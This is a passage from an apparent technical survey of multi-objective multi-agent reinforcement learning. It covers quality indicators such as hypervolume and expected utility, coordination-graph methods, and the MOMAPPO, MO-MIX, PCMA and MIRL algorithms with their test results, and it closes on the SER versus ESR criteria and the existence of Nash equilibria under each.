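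With reference point (0, 0), the fast policy covers a rectangle of area 4 × 1 and the frugal policy one of 1 × 4. They overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is 7. The middle policy covers a 2 × 2 square, of which only a corner of area 1 is new, so adding it raises the hypervolume to 8. The better of the fast and frugal policies scores 2.5 when w = 0.5, rising steadily to 4 as w approaches 0 or 1. If all weights are equally likely, the expected utility is 3.25. The middle policy is never the best choice, so adding it doesn't change the expected utility.

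| Set | Cardinality | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and frugal | 2 | 7 | 3.25 |
| Fast, frugal and middle | 3 | 8 | 3.25 |
| Fast, frugal and shared coin | 3 | 9.25 | 3.25 |

Whether the middle policy improves the set depends on the user. It adds nothing for a company that uses a weighted sum, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that hypervolume is the wrong indicator for such users. But for a company that judges policies by their weaker objective and can't randomise, the middle policy raises utility from 1 to 2, and expected utility with linear weights does not measure this gain.

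Both indicators also depend on choices that have little to do with the policies. For hypervolume, one such choice is the reference point, which is typically an estimate of the worst possible value on each objective. If the robots' three policies were the only ones possible, that estimate would be (1, 1) rather than (0, 0), and this change reverses the ranking. Measured from (0, 0), the fast and frugal policies together score 7 and the middle policy alone scores 4. Measured from (1, 1), the fast and frugal policies together score 0, because each is at the minimum on one objective, and the middle policy scores 1.

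Expected utility depends on the choice of units. If the company measured energy in units a tenth of the size, all the energy values would be ten times higher, and the frugal policy would be best for about 91% of weights instead of half. Drawing weights uniformly therefore implies a view about what users are likely to want.

The indicators can also give different sizes for the same improvement. On the dam problem, Hayes and colleagues also trained a method that learns many trade-offs at once. At one point in training, the expected utility of its policies almost doubled, while their hypervolume rose by only 30%.

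### A single score again?

Methods that keep rewards separate during training may still have their results reduced to a single number afterwards. Felten and colleagues note that this introduces bias, so researchers often report several indicators. Some measure convergence, or how close the policies are to the best achievable, and others measure diversity, or how varied the choices are.

Reporting several indicators helps because their disagreements are informative. If hypervolume rises and expected utility doesn't, as with the middle policy, the new policy is probably useful only to users with non-linear preferences. But several indicators don't produce a ranking when they disagree, and some add little. For example, a single policy worth (5, 5) would make the other three unnecessary, yet cardinality would fall from 3 to 1 even though the set has improved. Hypervolume doesn't have this flaw,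 because if every policy in one set is matched or dominated by a policy in another, the second set's hypervolume is at least as large. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) gives this property as the reason hypervolume is so widely used.

Hayes and colleagues would rather choose an indicator to suit the user. If utility is measurable, as revenue is, researchers can compare sets by the revenue they bring in. If not, they can use expected utility under a realistic distribution of utility functions, or the most utility any user could lose by being limited to the set. A related indicator, additive ε, is the smallest amount that must be added to every value in a set for it to match the whole front. Without the middle policy, the robots' set has an ε of 1. Hayes and colleagues prefer this indicator to hypervolume because it can be used to bound a user's loss of utility. When something is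 known about the user, choosing the indicator accordingly seems better than reporting many indicators and leaving readers to weigh them.

A single score also does less harm when it is applied after training than before it. An indicator used only to compare algorithms still lets the user choose from the whole set of policies, whereas training with a fixed weighted sum produces just one. This advantage disappears if the algorithm uses the indicator to decide what to learn, as some tree-search methods do with hypervolume.

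This assumes that the value vectors are accurate. Learning algorithms only estimate them, so the best policy may look worse than it is, and the policy the user chooses may disappoint. Hayes and colleagues recommend testing every policy in the set separately before the user chooses one.

### Why teams have larger coverage sets

Each added agent gives a team many more joint actions, and so many more ways to trade one objective against another. Suppose the company has ten depots, each with the same three policies, and that the depots' values add up. There are then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint policies. Two depots on the middle policy together contribute (4, 4), while one fast and one frugal depot together contribute (5, 5), so at most one depot should use the middle policy. The Pareto front therefore has 21 vectors, and each further depot adds two more. The convex coverage set still needs only two joint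 policies, one with all depots fast and one with all depots frugal.

Both sets can be larger if each depot trades speed for energy at a different rate. The depots then switch from frugal to fast one at a time as the weight on speed rises, so the convex coverage set needs 11 policies. The Pareto front may contain all 1,024 combinations of fast and frugal depots.

These depots don't affect one another. More often, each agent affects a few others. For example, a mining company might send one van from each village to a nearby mine, where only neighbouring villages can use the same mine. A coordination graph represents this loose coupling by splitting the team's payoff into a sum of local payoffs, each of which depends on only a few agents. With several objectives, the local payoffs are vectors.

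Roijers and colleagues use an example with three agents, who each choose action A or B. One local payoff depends on agents 1 and 2, the other on agents 2 and 3.

| Actions | Payoff from agents 1 and 2 | Payoff from agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (4, 1) | (3, 1) |
| A, B | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| B, A | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| B, B | (3, 6) | (1, 1) |

Their method removes one agent at a time, keeping only that agent's useful responses to its neighbours:

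1. Agent 3 affects only agent 2. If agent 2 chooses A, agent 3 can add (3, 1) or (1, 3), and both are worth keeping. If agent 2 chooses B, only (1, 1) is.
2. Next comes agent 2. If agent 1 chooses A, the possible totals are (7, 2), (5, 4) and (1, 1), and the last of these drops out. If agent 1 chooses B, they are (4, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 7), and (4, 7) dominates the others.
3. This leaves (7, 2), (5, 4) and (4, 7) for agent 1. None dominates another, but an even mixture of (7, 2) and (4, 7) is worth (5.5, 4.5). The convex coverage set therefore drops (5, 4), just as it dropped the robots' middle policy.

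Discarding responses early is safe because the team's payoff is a sum. A response that is never the best locally, whatever the weights, can't be needed for the best total. Each step considers only the joint actions of one agent and its current neighbours. A chain of 20 agents with two actions each has about a million joint actions, but removing an agent from the end involves only four combinations. The sets of vectors kept at each step can still grow, so it helps to discard as many as possible.

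*Multi-Objective Variable Elimination for Collaborative Graphical Games* (2013), by the same researchers, reports running times. On a mining problem, checking every joint action took more than 100 seconds with more than 15 agents. Variable elimination with convex coverage sets took less than ten seconds even with 100 agents. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, whereas with Pareto sets it seemed to grow quadratically. The advantage was smaller on random graphs with five objectives, where elimination became faster than checking every joint action at 12 agents and was 17.6 times faster at 22.

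Another approach is to solve a series of single-objective problems with different weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that repeating such runs doesn't guarantee a complete convex coverage set. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2014), in *Linear Support for Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs*, solve this problem by using the policies already found to choose the next weight. For the delivery robots, their algorithm first puts all the weight on speed and then all of it on energy, which finds the fast and frugal policies. Both score 2.5 at w = 0.5, and any missing policy would bring the largest improvement at such a crossing point. The algorithm tries w = 0.5 next, finds nothing better, and stops after three runs with proof that the set is complete. On larger problems, it can stop early and report the most that any user with a linear utility function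 could lose. It works best with few objectives, because the number of crossing points grows quickly as objectives are added.

*Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) adapts elimination for users who judge each outcome rather than the average, by keeping distributions of returns instead of average vectors. In every version, the savings depend on the graph being sparse. If every agent affects every other, removing even the first agent requires going through all the joint actions.

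## How teams learn several trade-offs: algorithms and test results

Variable elimination and linear support work on problems whose payoffs are known. A team that learns by trial and error has to estimate its payoffs, usually with neural networks, while its members' policies keep changing. The simplest method retrains the team for each set of objective weights. Later methods train one network that takes these weights as input, or give each agent its own weights.

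### One policy per weight vector

Researchers call this repeated training an outer loop because the search over weights surrounds an ordinary single-objective learner. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam (2016) combined such a loop with deep neural networks and used linear support to pick the weights.

MOMAland's main baseline for teams, MOMAPPO, puts an outer loop around MAPPO, a popular multi-agent algorithm in which a central critic guides small policy updates. For each weight vector, it goes through four steps:

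1. Rescale the rewards so that the objectives have similar ranges.
2. Replace each reward vector with its weighted sum.
3. Train a joint policy with MAPPO for a fixed number of steps.
4. Measure the policy's return on each original objective, and keep the policy if no other policy found so far dominates it.

Felten and colleagues tested MOMAPPO on a simulated task in which two-legged walkers carry a long package and must move forward while keeping it steady. They trained a policy for each of 20 evenly spread weight vectors, using 500,000 steps per vector, and repeated the procedure ten times. The policy sets improved during training on cardinality, hypervolume and expected utility. But in the repetition with the largest hypervolume, only 4 of the 20 policies were undominated, so most of the training contributed nothing to the final set. Some waste is to be expected, because nearby weights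 often have the same best policy and training that gets stuck produces a dominated one. MOMAPPO also starts from scratch for each weight vector, and Felten and colleagues suggest sharing what is learned for one vector with the next.

The library can also merge all the agents into one, so that single-agent algorithms for several objectives apply directly. Felten and colleagues tried two of these, PCN and GPI-LS, on an 8 × 8 grid where two agents collect items of three colours, each a separate objective. Over five runs of 150,000 steps, the two algorithms reached similar hypervolume and expected utility, and PCN found about one more trade-off on average. Merging is practical for two agents but not for large teams, because the number of joint actions grows too quickly as agents are added.

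### What the benchmarks cover

MOMAland contains 13 environments, including board games and tasks in which drones surround a target or tourists choose a section of beach. Some are one-shot games and others last for many steps, and the agents may see everything or only their surroundings. Most environments have two or three objectives, although a version of Connect Four can have up to 20 because each column of the board can count as a separate objective.

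Felten and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their library. For most of the environments, nobody knows the true Pareto front, so researchers can compare algorithms with one another but can't tell how far any of them is from the best possible result. Only one environment, in which drones chase a fleeing target, has random transitions. The library also has no games in which agents hold private information about their own type. The drone tasks are highly simplified, since they leave out flight physics and each drone jumps straight to its new position at every step.

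The library's largest experiment has 4,200 simulated drivers, who choose among three routes through a small road network. Each driver learns independently, using Q-learning on a weighted sum of travel time and tolls. The network is an example of Braess's paradox, in which a shortcut makes everyone slower because everyone takes it. When drivers cared only about time, they all took the shortcut and the average journey took 18 units of time. When they put a weight of at least 0.5 on tolls, they split between the other two routes and the average fell to 15, so adding a second objective improved the outcome on the first. This happened because the tolls rise with the traffic on each road, so drivers who care about tolls take account of the congestion they cause.

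A team reward had a similar effect in the beach problem, where tourists want sections that are neither too crowded nor too empty and have an even mix of two types of people. Felten and colleagues reproduced an earlier study in simulations with 50 and 100 independent learners. The learners did better when each was rewarded for the whole beach rather than for its own section. But in both cases they did better early in training, while still exploring, than later.

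MOSMAC, a 2025 benchmark by Minghong Geng, Shubham Pateria and colleagues, has multi-objective tasks that a team must complete in sequence. Xia and Herrmann say it contributes longer time horizons. In a long task, a team that trades one objective against another early on may not see the consequences until much later.

### One network for every trade-off

*MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023) extends the value-combining method QMIX to vector rewards and avoids retraining by giving the agents the weights as an input. Each agent's network receives the agent's observation, its previous action and the weights, and has a memory of earlier steps. For each available action, it outputs one value per objective, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum. An observation contains many more numbers than a pair of weights, so Hu and colleagues feed in seven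 copies of the weights so that they still affect the network's output.

During training, a second network combines the agents' values for each objective into one team value, using a separate track for each objective. The weights in each track are never negative, so raising one agent's value can't lower the team's. With a single objective, this guarantees that if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, together they choose the joint action with the highest team value.

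Hu and colleagues state that the same holds for a weighted sum of several objectives, but non-negative connections alone don't ensure this. Suppose speed and energy have equal weights, and an agent values action A at (1, 0) and action B at (0, 2). The weighted sums are 0.5 and 1, so the agent picks B. If the speed track multiplies the agent's value by 10 and the energy track leaves it unchanged, the team values are (10, 0) and (0, 2). Their weighted sums are 5 and 1, so A would be better for the team. Training may bring the tracks to similar scales, but the constraint doesn't guarantee it.

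MO-MIX gets more out of each experience than an outer loop does. It stores rewards as vectors, so an episode that went badly under one set of weights can still teach the network something about another. When it updates its estimate for weights w, it also considers several other sets of weights w′. The target is

y = r + γQ(next step, a\*, w\*),

where a\* and w\* are the joint action and the set of weights, among those considered, that maximise w · Q. A good policy that the network learned for one trade-off can therefore improve its estimates for another. MO-MIX also trains more often on the parts of the weight range where it has found few solutions. Without this feature, it did worse on all four measures that Hu and colleagues used.

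The MO-MIX experiments used two simulated environments, each with two objectives. In the first, three agents on a flat surface had to stay close to three landmarks but far from one another. In the second, five StarCraft units had to damage the enemy and avoid taking damage. The baseline was an outer loop around QMIX.

| Environment | Method | Total training | Hypervolume | Undominated solutions |
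|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | MO-MIX | 75,000 episodes | 11,081 | 40.4 |
| Landmarks | QMIX, 41 weights | 1,025,000 episodes | 9,448 | 17 |
| Landmarks | QMIX, 101 weights | 2,525,000 episodes | 9,792 | 21 |
| StarCraft | MO-MIX | 5 million steps | 7,372 | 18.4 |
| StarCraft | QMIX, 41 weights | 41 million steps | 6,227 | 10 |

In the landmark task, the MO-MIX figures are averages over five runs, while Hu and colleagues describe only one sweep through the weights for each baseline. Each QMIX policy also trained for only 25,000 episodes, a third as many as the MO-MIX network. Even so, the efficiency gain is large, and adding more weights to the outer loop hardly helped.

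A later comparison by Xia and Herrmann found the opposite. They gave every method the same total of 5 million steps on four simulated tasks. On all four, MO-MIX had a lower hypervolume than PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, which used a central critic and was trained separately for each of 21 sets of weights. On one task, in which three agents must cover three landmarks, MO-MIX reached 1,213 and the better of two PPO versions reached 1,512. MO-MIX's solutions were close together but covered only a small part of the range.

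This test put MO-MIX at a disadvantage. The other methods could move in any direction at any strength, while MO-MIX had to choose among five moves. Xia and Herrmann also trained it on weights 0.05 apart, although Hu and colleagues had found clearly worse results with that spacing than with 0.0125. Because the two comparisons used different learners as baselines, neither isolates the effect of using one network instead of many. That would require training the same learner with one network and with many, on the same budget.

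MO-MIX compares the values of all available actions, so it can't control a quantity with infinitely many settings, such as the torque of a motor. Actor-critic methods avoid this problem because the policy network outputs an action directly and the critic only has to score it. MOMA-AC, published in 2026 by Adam Callaghan, Karl Mason and Patrick Mannion, is an actor-critic framework that uses preferences to guide the policies of teams with several objectives. Xia and Herrmann cite it as the work that extended the field to continuous state and action spaces.

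### Two cars at an intersection

In both MOMAPPO and MO-MIX, all agents use the same weights. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can harm a team. In their example, two self-driving cars meet at an intersection without traffic lights. They may both enter and collide if both strongly prefer efficiency, or both wait if both strongly prefer safety. It would be better for one to emphasise passing quickly and the other yielding.

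An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Suppose each car earns 1 point for efficiency if it goes and 1 point for safety if it yields. Both cars also receive a team reward of 0.5 if exactly one of them goes. Each car adds the team reward to the weighted sum of its own points.

| Weight on efficiency, car A | Weight on efficiency, car B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | both go and collide |
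| 0.1 | 0.1 | both wait |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | each wants to do the opposite of the other |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | A goes, B yields |

With a weight of 0.9, car A gets 0.9 for going even if B also goes, but only 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for yielding, so it always goes. With equal weights of 0.5, either car could go first. Giving the cars different weights determines which one does.

The harm arises because each car applies the weights to its own points, and those points can outweigh the team reward. If the team reward were 1 or more, no choice of weights would make both cars always go or always wait. If both cars received the same reward vector, as in MO-MIX, the best joint policy for any shared weights could still have one car go and the other yield, although the agents may have trouble learning these different roles.

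### PCMA: learning who should want what

Wang and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called PCMA. Their agents share a team reward, such as winning a game, which usually arrives rarely. Each agent also gets frequent feedback on several objectives of its own, for instance its distance to each of two landmarks. Agent i maximises

Uᵢ = J_team + pᵢ · Jᵢ,

where J_team is the expected team return, Jᵢ is the vector of the agent's returns on its own objectives and pᵢ is its weights, which add up to one. The weights are a means to an end, since PCMA looks for those that lead the agents to an equilibrium with the highest team return.

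In PCMA, each agent has two networks, a planner and an actor. The planner samples a set of weights from a learned distribution based on the agent's observation. The actor picks an action based on the observation and those weights. During training, one critic estimates the team's return, and other critics estimate each agent's return on each objective. The actor learns from a mixture of team and individual feedback. The planner learns only from the team's return and a bonus when agents' weights differ. Because the actor outputs actions directly, PCMA also works with continuous actions.

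The case for the bonus rests on a theorem about a single learning step. Let bᵢ be a vector with one number per objective, which measures how much agent i would help the team by improving on that objective. (Formally, it is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the agent's policy, one of the team return and one of the agent's return on the objective.) Let p̄ and b̄ be the averages over all N agents. After a step of size η, the team return rises by at least

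η Σᵢ‖∇ᵢJ_team‖² + ηN(p̄ · b̄ + κD) + o(η).

The first term is the gain from following the team reward directly. The term p̄ · b̄ is positive if the agents' average weights favour objectives that help the team, and negative if they favour objectives that hurt it. D is half the average squared distance between pairs of agents' weights, so it measures how much the weights differ. The remainder o(η) becomes negligible for small steps.

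The theorem assumes that for some κ > 0 and every agent whose weights differ from the average,

(pᵢ − p̄) · (bᵢ − b̄) ≥ κ‖pᵢ − p̄‖².

The assumption requires an agent that departs from the average to do so towards objectives on which its own progress is especially useful to the team. The theorem's result depends largely on this assumption, because the exact first-order effect of giving agents different weights is η times the sum of the left-hand sides, and the assumption requires each of them to be positive. The theorem therefore shows that well-assigned differences help, but not that the planner will find them, and the bonus rewards good and bad differences equally.

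Wang and colleagues illustrate the same point with a small game. Two agents each choose a number, with some random noise. The team does best if the first agent's number averages 0.5 and the second's averages −0.5. Each agent also has two objectives of its own, to choose a number near +1 and to choose one near −1.

| Agent 1's weights on +1 and −1 | Agent 2's weights on +1 and −1 | Where they settle | Team return below the best |
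|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 |

The first row shows the best result possible with shared weights. Giving the agents different weights reaches the optimum in the second row, but swapping those weights between the agents in the third row gives a worse result than sharing weights, even though the weights differ by the same amount.

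A second theorem limits how far the agents end up from equilibrium when the planner keeps changing the weights, since each set of weights creates a different game with its own equilibrium. Suppose that each update multiplies the agents' distance from the current equilibrium by a fraction ρ, and that a change in weights moves the equilibrium by at most C times the size of that change. If the weights change by at most δ per update, the distance eventually stays within Cδ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and C = 1, this limit is 10δ. The theorem supports changing the weights slowly, but it holds only near an equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that the agents will find a good one to begin with.

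### How well PCMA works

Wang and colleagues compared PCMA with three standard algorithms, MADDPG, IPPO and MAPPO, over three runs per task, all in simulation. The baselines received the same individual feedback with equal weights on each objective. On the six tasks with a success rate, the results were:

| Task | Agents | Objectives | Best baseline | PCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover two landmarks | 2 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
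| Catch two prey safely | 4 | 3 | 91% | 96% |
| Drones catch a target | 4 | 2 | 87% | 94% |
| StarCraft, 3 units | 3 | 2 | 97% | 97% |
| StarCraft, 5 units | 5 | 2 | 97% | 100% |
| StarCraft, 8 units | 8 | 2 | 80% | 87% |

In the landmark task, the two agents learned to prefer different landmarks, as intended. Most of the other gains are small given that each method was run only three times. On the largest StarCraft map, for instance, the best baseline's success rate had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In a version of the package-carrying task with three walkers, PCMA's walkers went furthest, averaging 94 units (standard deviation 31) against 75 (standard deviation 21) for the best baseline. The run times that Wang and colleagues report for PCMA range from 12 minutes to four and a half hours on a single graphics processor, so more runs would have been feasible.

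PCMA was also tested on the problem that motivated it. In CARLA, a driving simulator, up to ten cars at a time crossed a four-way intersection without traffic lights. The learned policy controlled only each car's speed, and no separate system prevented collisions. This version of PCMA had no planner. Cars from the north and east started with a weight of 0.6 on efficiency and cars from the south and west with 0.4, and a learned adjustment changed these weights during training. The main baseline was SAC, a single-agent algorithm. Each result is the average of three runs.

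| Method | Completed route | Collided | Completions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 68.6% | 31.4% | 1,692 |
| PCMA | 69.6% | 30.4% | 1,716 |
| SAC, repeated | 67.9% | 32.1% | 1,674 |
| PCMA, weights kept apart | 68.0% | 23.3% | 1,192 |

The first PCMA version performed about as well as SAC. The second added a term that kept the two groups' weights at least 0.25 apart. Collisions fell by about nine percentage points, but the number of cars completing their routes did not rise, and throughput fell by 29%. The collision rate also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Separating the weights therefore made the cars more cautious but did not produce the smooth division between going and yielding in the original example.

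### MIRL: credit for each objective

Xia and Herrmann's method, MIRL, also gives agents different weights but keeps the trade-off the user wants for the team. The user sets the team's weights, which MIRL uses to evaluate the result. Each agent's own weights affect only how it learns.

The method applies COMA's comparison between an agent's action and its alternatives to each objective separately. Suppose a robot's action gives the team a value of (10, −4) on speed and energy, and the robot's likely alternatives would have averaged (7, −3). The robot's credit is (3, −1), because its action made the team faster but used more energy. Weights of 0.5 each turn this credit into a signal of +1, which encourages the action, but weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on energy give −0.2, which discourages it.

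To learn the individual weights, MIRL repeats a cycle:

1. The agents act, and MIRL computes each agent's credit on every objective.
2. It updates the policy, combining each agent's credits with that agent's individual weights.
3. The agents act again with the new policy, and MIRL scores this new experience with the team's weights.
4. It calculates how slightly different individual weights in step 2 would have changed the score in step 3, and adjusts them in the direction that improves it.

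The quantity in step 4 is called a meta-gradient because it measures the effect of changing how the agents learn, rather than how they act. Xia and Herrmann track this effect only through the latest policy update, since tracking it through many would take a lot of computation. In the static version, MIRL-S, each agent has one set of weights. In the dynamic version, MIRL-D, another network sets each agent's weights at every step, based on what the agent has observed.

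Xia and Herrmann tested both on four simulated tasks on a flat surface. In three of them, three agents cover landmarks, form a circle or form a line. In the fourth, Reference, two agents each know only the other's destination and have to communicate it. All four tasks have two objectives, completing the task and saving energy, and sending messages in Reference also uses energy. Every method except MO-MIX trained a separate policy for each of 21 sets of team weights. The table shows hypervolumes averaged over three runs. MO-COMA is MIRL without individual weights.

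| Task | PPO with central critic | MO-COMA | MIRL-S | MIRL-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,581 | 1,595 |
| Circle | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,187 | 2,196 |
| Line | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,957 | 1,966 |
| Reference | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 | 2,587 |

MIRL-D had the highest average on every task, but it led MO-COMA by only 0.4% to 1.6%. On the line task, the lead was 7 points, with standard deviations of about 25. The individual weights changed as intended. In the landmark task, MIRL-D gave agents different weights at different moments of the same episode. Xia and Herrmann acknowledge that their tasks don't let them tie these changes to particular roles or behaviour.

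The larger improvement, between 4% and 15%, is from PPO to MO-COMA. Keeping the objectives separate may not be the reason. When every agent uses the team's weights w,

w · (Q(a) − average Q) = w · Q(a) − average of w · Q,

so combining the credits afterwards gives the same signal as combining the objectives first and running ordinary COMA. The critic does have to predict two numbers instead of one, which may help it learn, but MO-COMA also differs from the PPO baseline in its credit assignment and its network design. The experiments include no version of COMA with a single score, which would have separated these effects.

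### Several objectives, or more training signal?

A method can use several objectives without letting the user choose between them. Rădulescu and colleagues mention multi-objectivisation, in which the designer adds artificial objectives to a single-objective problem to improve performance on the original one. PCMA is similar in that it evaluates success by one team reward and uses the individual objectives as guidance. MO-MIX and MIRL, by contrast, produce a range of trade-offs for the user.

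The baselines received the same individual feedback as PCMA, so extra reward information can't explain PCMA's advantage, but PCMA processes that feedback differently, with separate critics for the team and for each objective. The most informative comparison is therefore the one where Wang and colleagues changed only how PCMA chose weights. On the task with two landmarks, the learned planner did better than random weights and better than giving both agents the same weights. But this task suits the method unusually well. Each objective is the distance to one landmark, so choosing an objective amounts to choosing a role. The designer has already divided the task into these roles, and the planner only has to assign them.

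In the small number game, agents that ignored their own objectives and followed only the team reward would also settle at 0.5 and −0.5, the best possible outcome. Well-chosen weights only remove the harm that badly chosen ones cause, although they do make the first small step towards the optimum about twice as large. Faster progress could help in tasks where the team reward is rare, because agents that follow it alone may learn very little. Wang and colleagues don't report how PCMA compares with a team trained only on the team reward, so their results don't show how much of its success comes from the extra guidance. Their tests do suggest that too much guidance is harmful, since learning became unstable when they raised the coefficient on individual feedback from 0.2 to 0.5.

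The way a reward is formulated can also matter as much as the goal it expresses. Felten and colleagues found that their drones learned worse when the reward for approaching a target was the negative distance to it, so they instead rewarded the reduction in distance at each step, which expresses the same goal. When a method with several objectives beats one with a single score, part of the difference may come from rewards that are easier to learn from.

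## Utility of the average outcome or of each outcome

The delivery company can judge its robots by each day's outcome or by their long-run average, and whether it should use a shared coin flip to choose between fast and frugal days depends on which it uses. If utility is not a weighted sum of the objectives, this choice can change which policy is best and, with several agents, whether a stable outcome exists.

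### Two criteria

Let p be the payoff vector that an agent receives under a joint policy, and let u be that agent's utility function. There are two ways to combine utility with chance:

- SER (scalarised expected returns) applies the utility function to the average outcome, u(E[p]).
- ESR (expected scalarised returns) applies it to each outcome and then averages, E[u(p)].

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* illustrates the difference with a commuter who cares equally about speed and comfort and has the utility function u = p₁ · p₂. Half of the commuter's journeys are worth (0, 2) and half are worth (2, 0). The two criteria give

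ESR = ½ · u(0, 2) + ½ · u(2, 0) = 0,

SER = u(½ · 0 + ½ · 2, ½ · 2 + ½ · 0) = u(1, 1) = 1.

ESR suits a commuter who minds every slow or uncomfortable journey, while SER suits one who is satisfied if speed and comfort were balanced over the month. As a general rule, *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) recommends SER when the user's utility depends on the average over many plays, and ESR when it depends on the result of a single play. ESR therefore suits a patient who will have an operation only once.

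SER and ESR agree when utility is a weighted sum, because weighting the average outcome gives the same result as averaging the weighted outcomes. This has obscured an inconsistency in studies of Pareto-Nash equilibria, which don't require known utility functions. These studies often compare average payoff vectors, as in SER, but then apply weights to each entry in the payoff table, as in ESR. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* points out that this switch is valid only because the utility functions are linear.

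### A game with no equilibrium

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues constructed a two-player game, the "(Im)balancing act", in which the choice of criterion matters a great deal. Each player chooses left (L), middle (M) or right (R), and both receive the same payoff vector.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
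| **Player 1: R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

The two objectives, p₁ and p₂, always add up to 4. Player 1's utility is p₁² + p₂², which is highest when one objective is 4 and the other is 0. Player 2's utility is p₁ · p₂, which is highest when both objectives are 2.

Under SER, this game has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players may randomise. To see why, number the actions L = 0, M = 1 and R = 2. If the two players' numbers add up to s, the payoff is (4 − s, s). Let x and y be the players' average actions, each of which can be anything from 0 to 2, and let d = x + y − 2. The average payoff is then (2 − d, 2 + d), so the utilities are

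player 1: (2 − d)² + (2 + d)² = 8 + 2d²,

player 2: (2 − d)(2 + d) = 4 − d².

Player 2 can always make d equal to 0 by choosing y = 2 − x, so d must be 0 in any equilibrium. But when d is 0, player 1 gains from any change in x, and some change is always possible, so no equilibrium exists.

Under ESR, the players are in effect playing the trade-off game, which has single-number payoffs:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
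|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Player 1: M** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Player 1: R** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every finite game of this kind, and so for every finite game with vector payoffs under ESR. In one equilibrium here, player 1 chooses L or R with equal probability and player 2 always chooses M. Player 1 then gets 10 and player 2 gets 3, and neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

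The same policies are not an equilibrium under SER, because their average payoff of (2, 2) is worth only 8 to player 1, who could get 10 by always choosing L. In an ordinary game, if two actions are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good, and the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists depend on this. Under SER, L and R are each worth 10 to player 1 when player 2 chooses M, but an even mixture is worth 8. Player 1 therefore won't mix, although player 2 has reason to keep choosing M only if player 1 mixes.

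### Which utility functions guarantee an equilibrium

Player 1's taste for extremes causes the problem. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* proves that an equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Continuous means that small changes in payoffs never cause sudden jumps in utility. Quasiconcave means that a blend of two payoff vectors is never worse than the worse of the two:

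u(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≥ min{u(a), u(b)}, for any λ between 0 and 1.

Such a player values a mixture of two payoff vectors at least as much as the worse of the two. Player 2's utility function has this property when payoffs aren't negative, but Player 1's does not, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 and their midpoint, (2, 2), is worth only 8. The proof treats every mixed strategy as a single action in a larger game with infinitely many actions. If every player's utility function has the property, any mixture of a player's best responses is also a best response, and a known theorem for such games then guarantees an equilibrium.

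The guarantee fails if all players have strictly convex utility functions, for which the utility of a weighted average of two different vectors is always less than the same weighted average of their utilities. In the following game, both players have the utility function p₁² + p₂². The first vector in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 2) |
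| **Player 1: B** | (0, 1), (2, 0) | (0, 2), (0, 1) |

Player 1 gets 4 if the actions match and 1 if they differ, while player 2 gets 4 if they differ and 1 if they match, so no pair of fixed actions is stable. In an ordinary game, the players would reach a stable outcome by randomising, but a player with a strictly convex utility function would randomise only if both actions gave the same average vector. That never happens here, because A always gives a reward in the first objective and B always gives one in the second.

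Even when both criteria have equilibria, they may have none in common. Suppose two players receive identical payoffs of (1, 0) if both choose A, (0, 1) if their choices differ and (−10, 0) if both choose B. Each player's utility for a payoff (p₁, p₂) is 0.1p₁ + max(0, p₁) · max(0, p₂). Under ESR, "both A" is the only equilibrium and gives each player a utility of 0.1. Under SER, if one player always chooses A, the other does best to choose B 45% of the time, because the utility function rewards an average payoff with some of both objectives. That average is (0.55, 0.45), which gives each player a utility of 0.3025. This is an equilibrium, and so is the same arrangement with the roles reversed, but "both A" is not.

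If payoffs are deterministic, every pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR, whatever the utility functions. A pure joint policy has only one outcome, so both criteria give it the same utility, and a player who can't gain by mixing can't gain by switching to another action either. The converse can fail because a player under SER may gain by mixing, as "both A" shows.

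The converse does hold if all the utility functions are quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two payoff vectors is never better than the better of the two. Mixing then has no advantage, so both criteria have the same pure equilibria. Applying the utility functions to the payoff table and checking each cell finds them all. Some games have none, such as the one where player 1 wants to match and player 2 doesn't. Weighted sums are both quasiconcave and quasiconvex.

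### A coin tossed once

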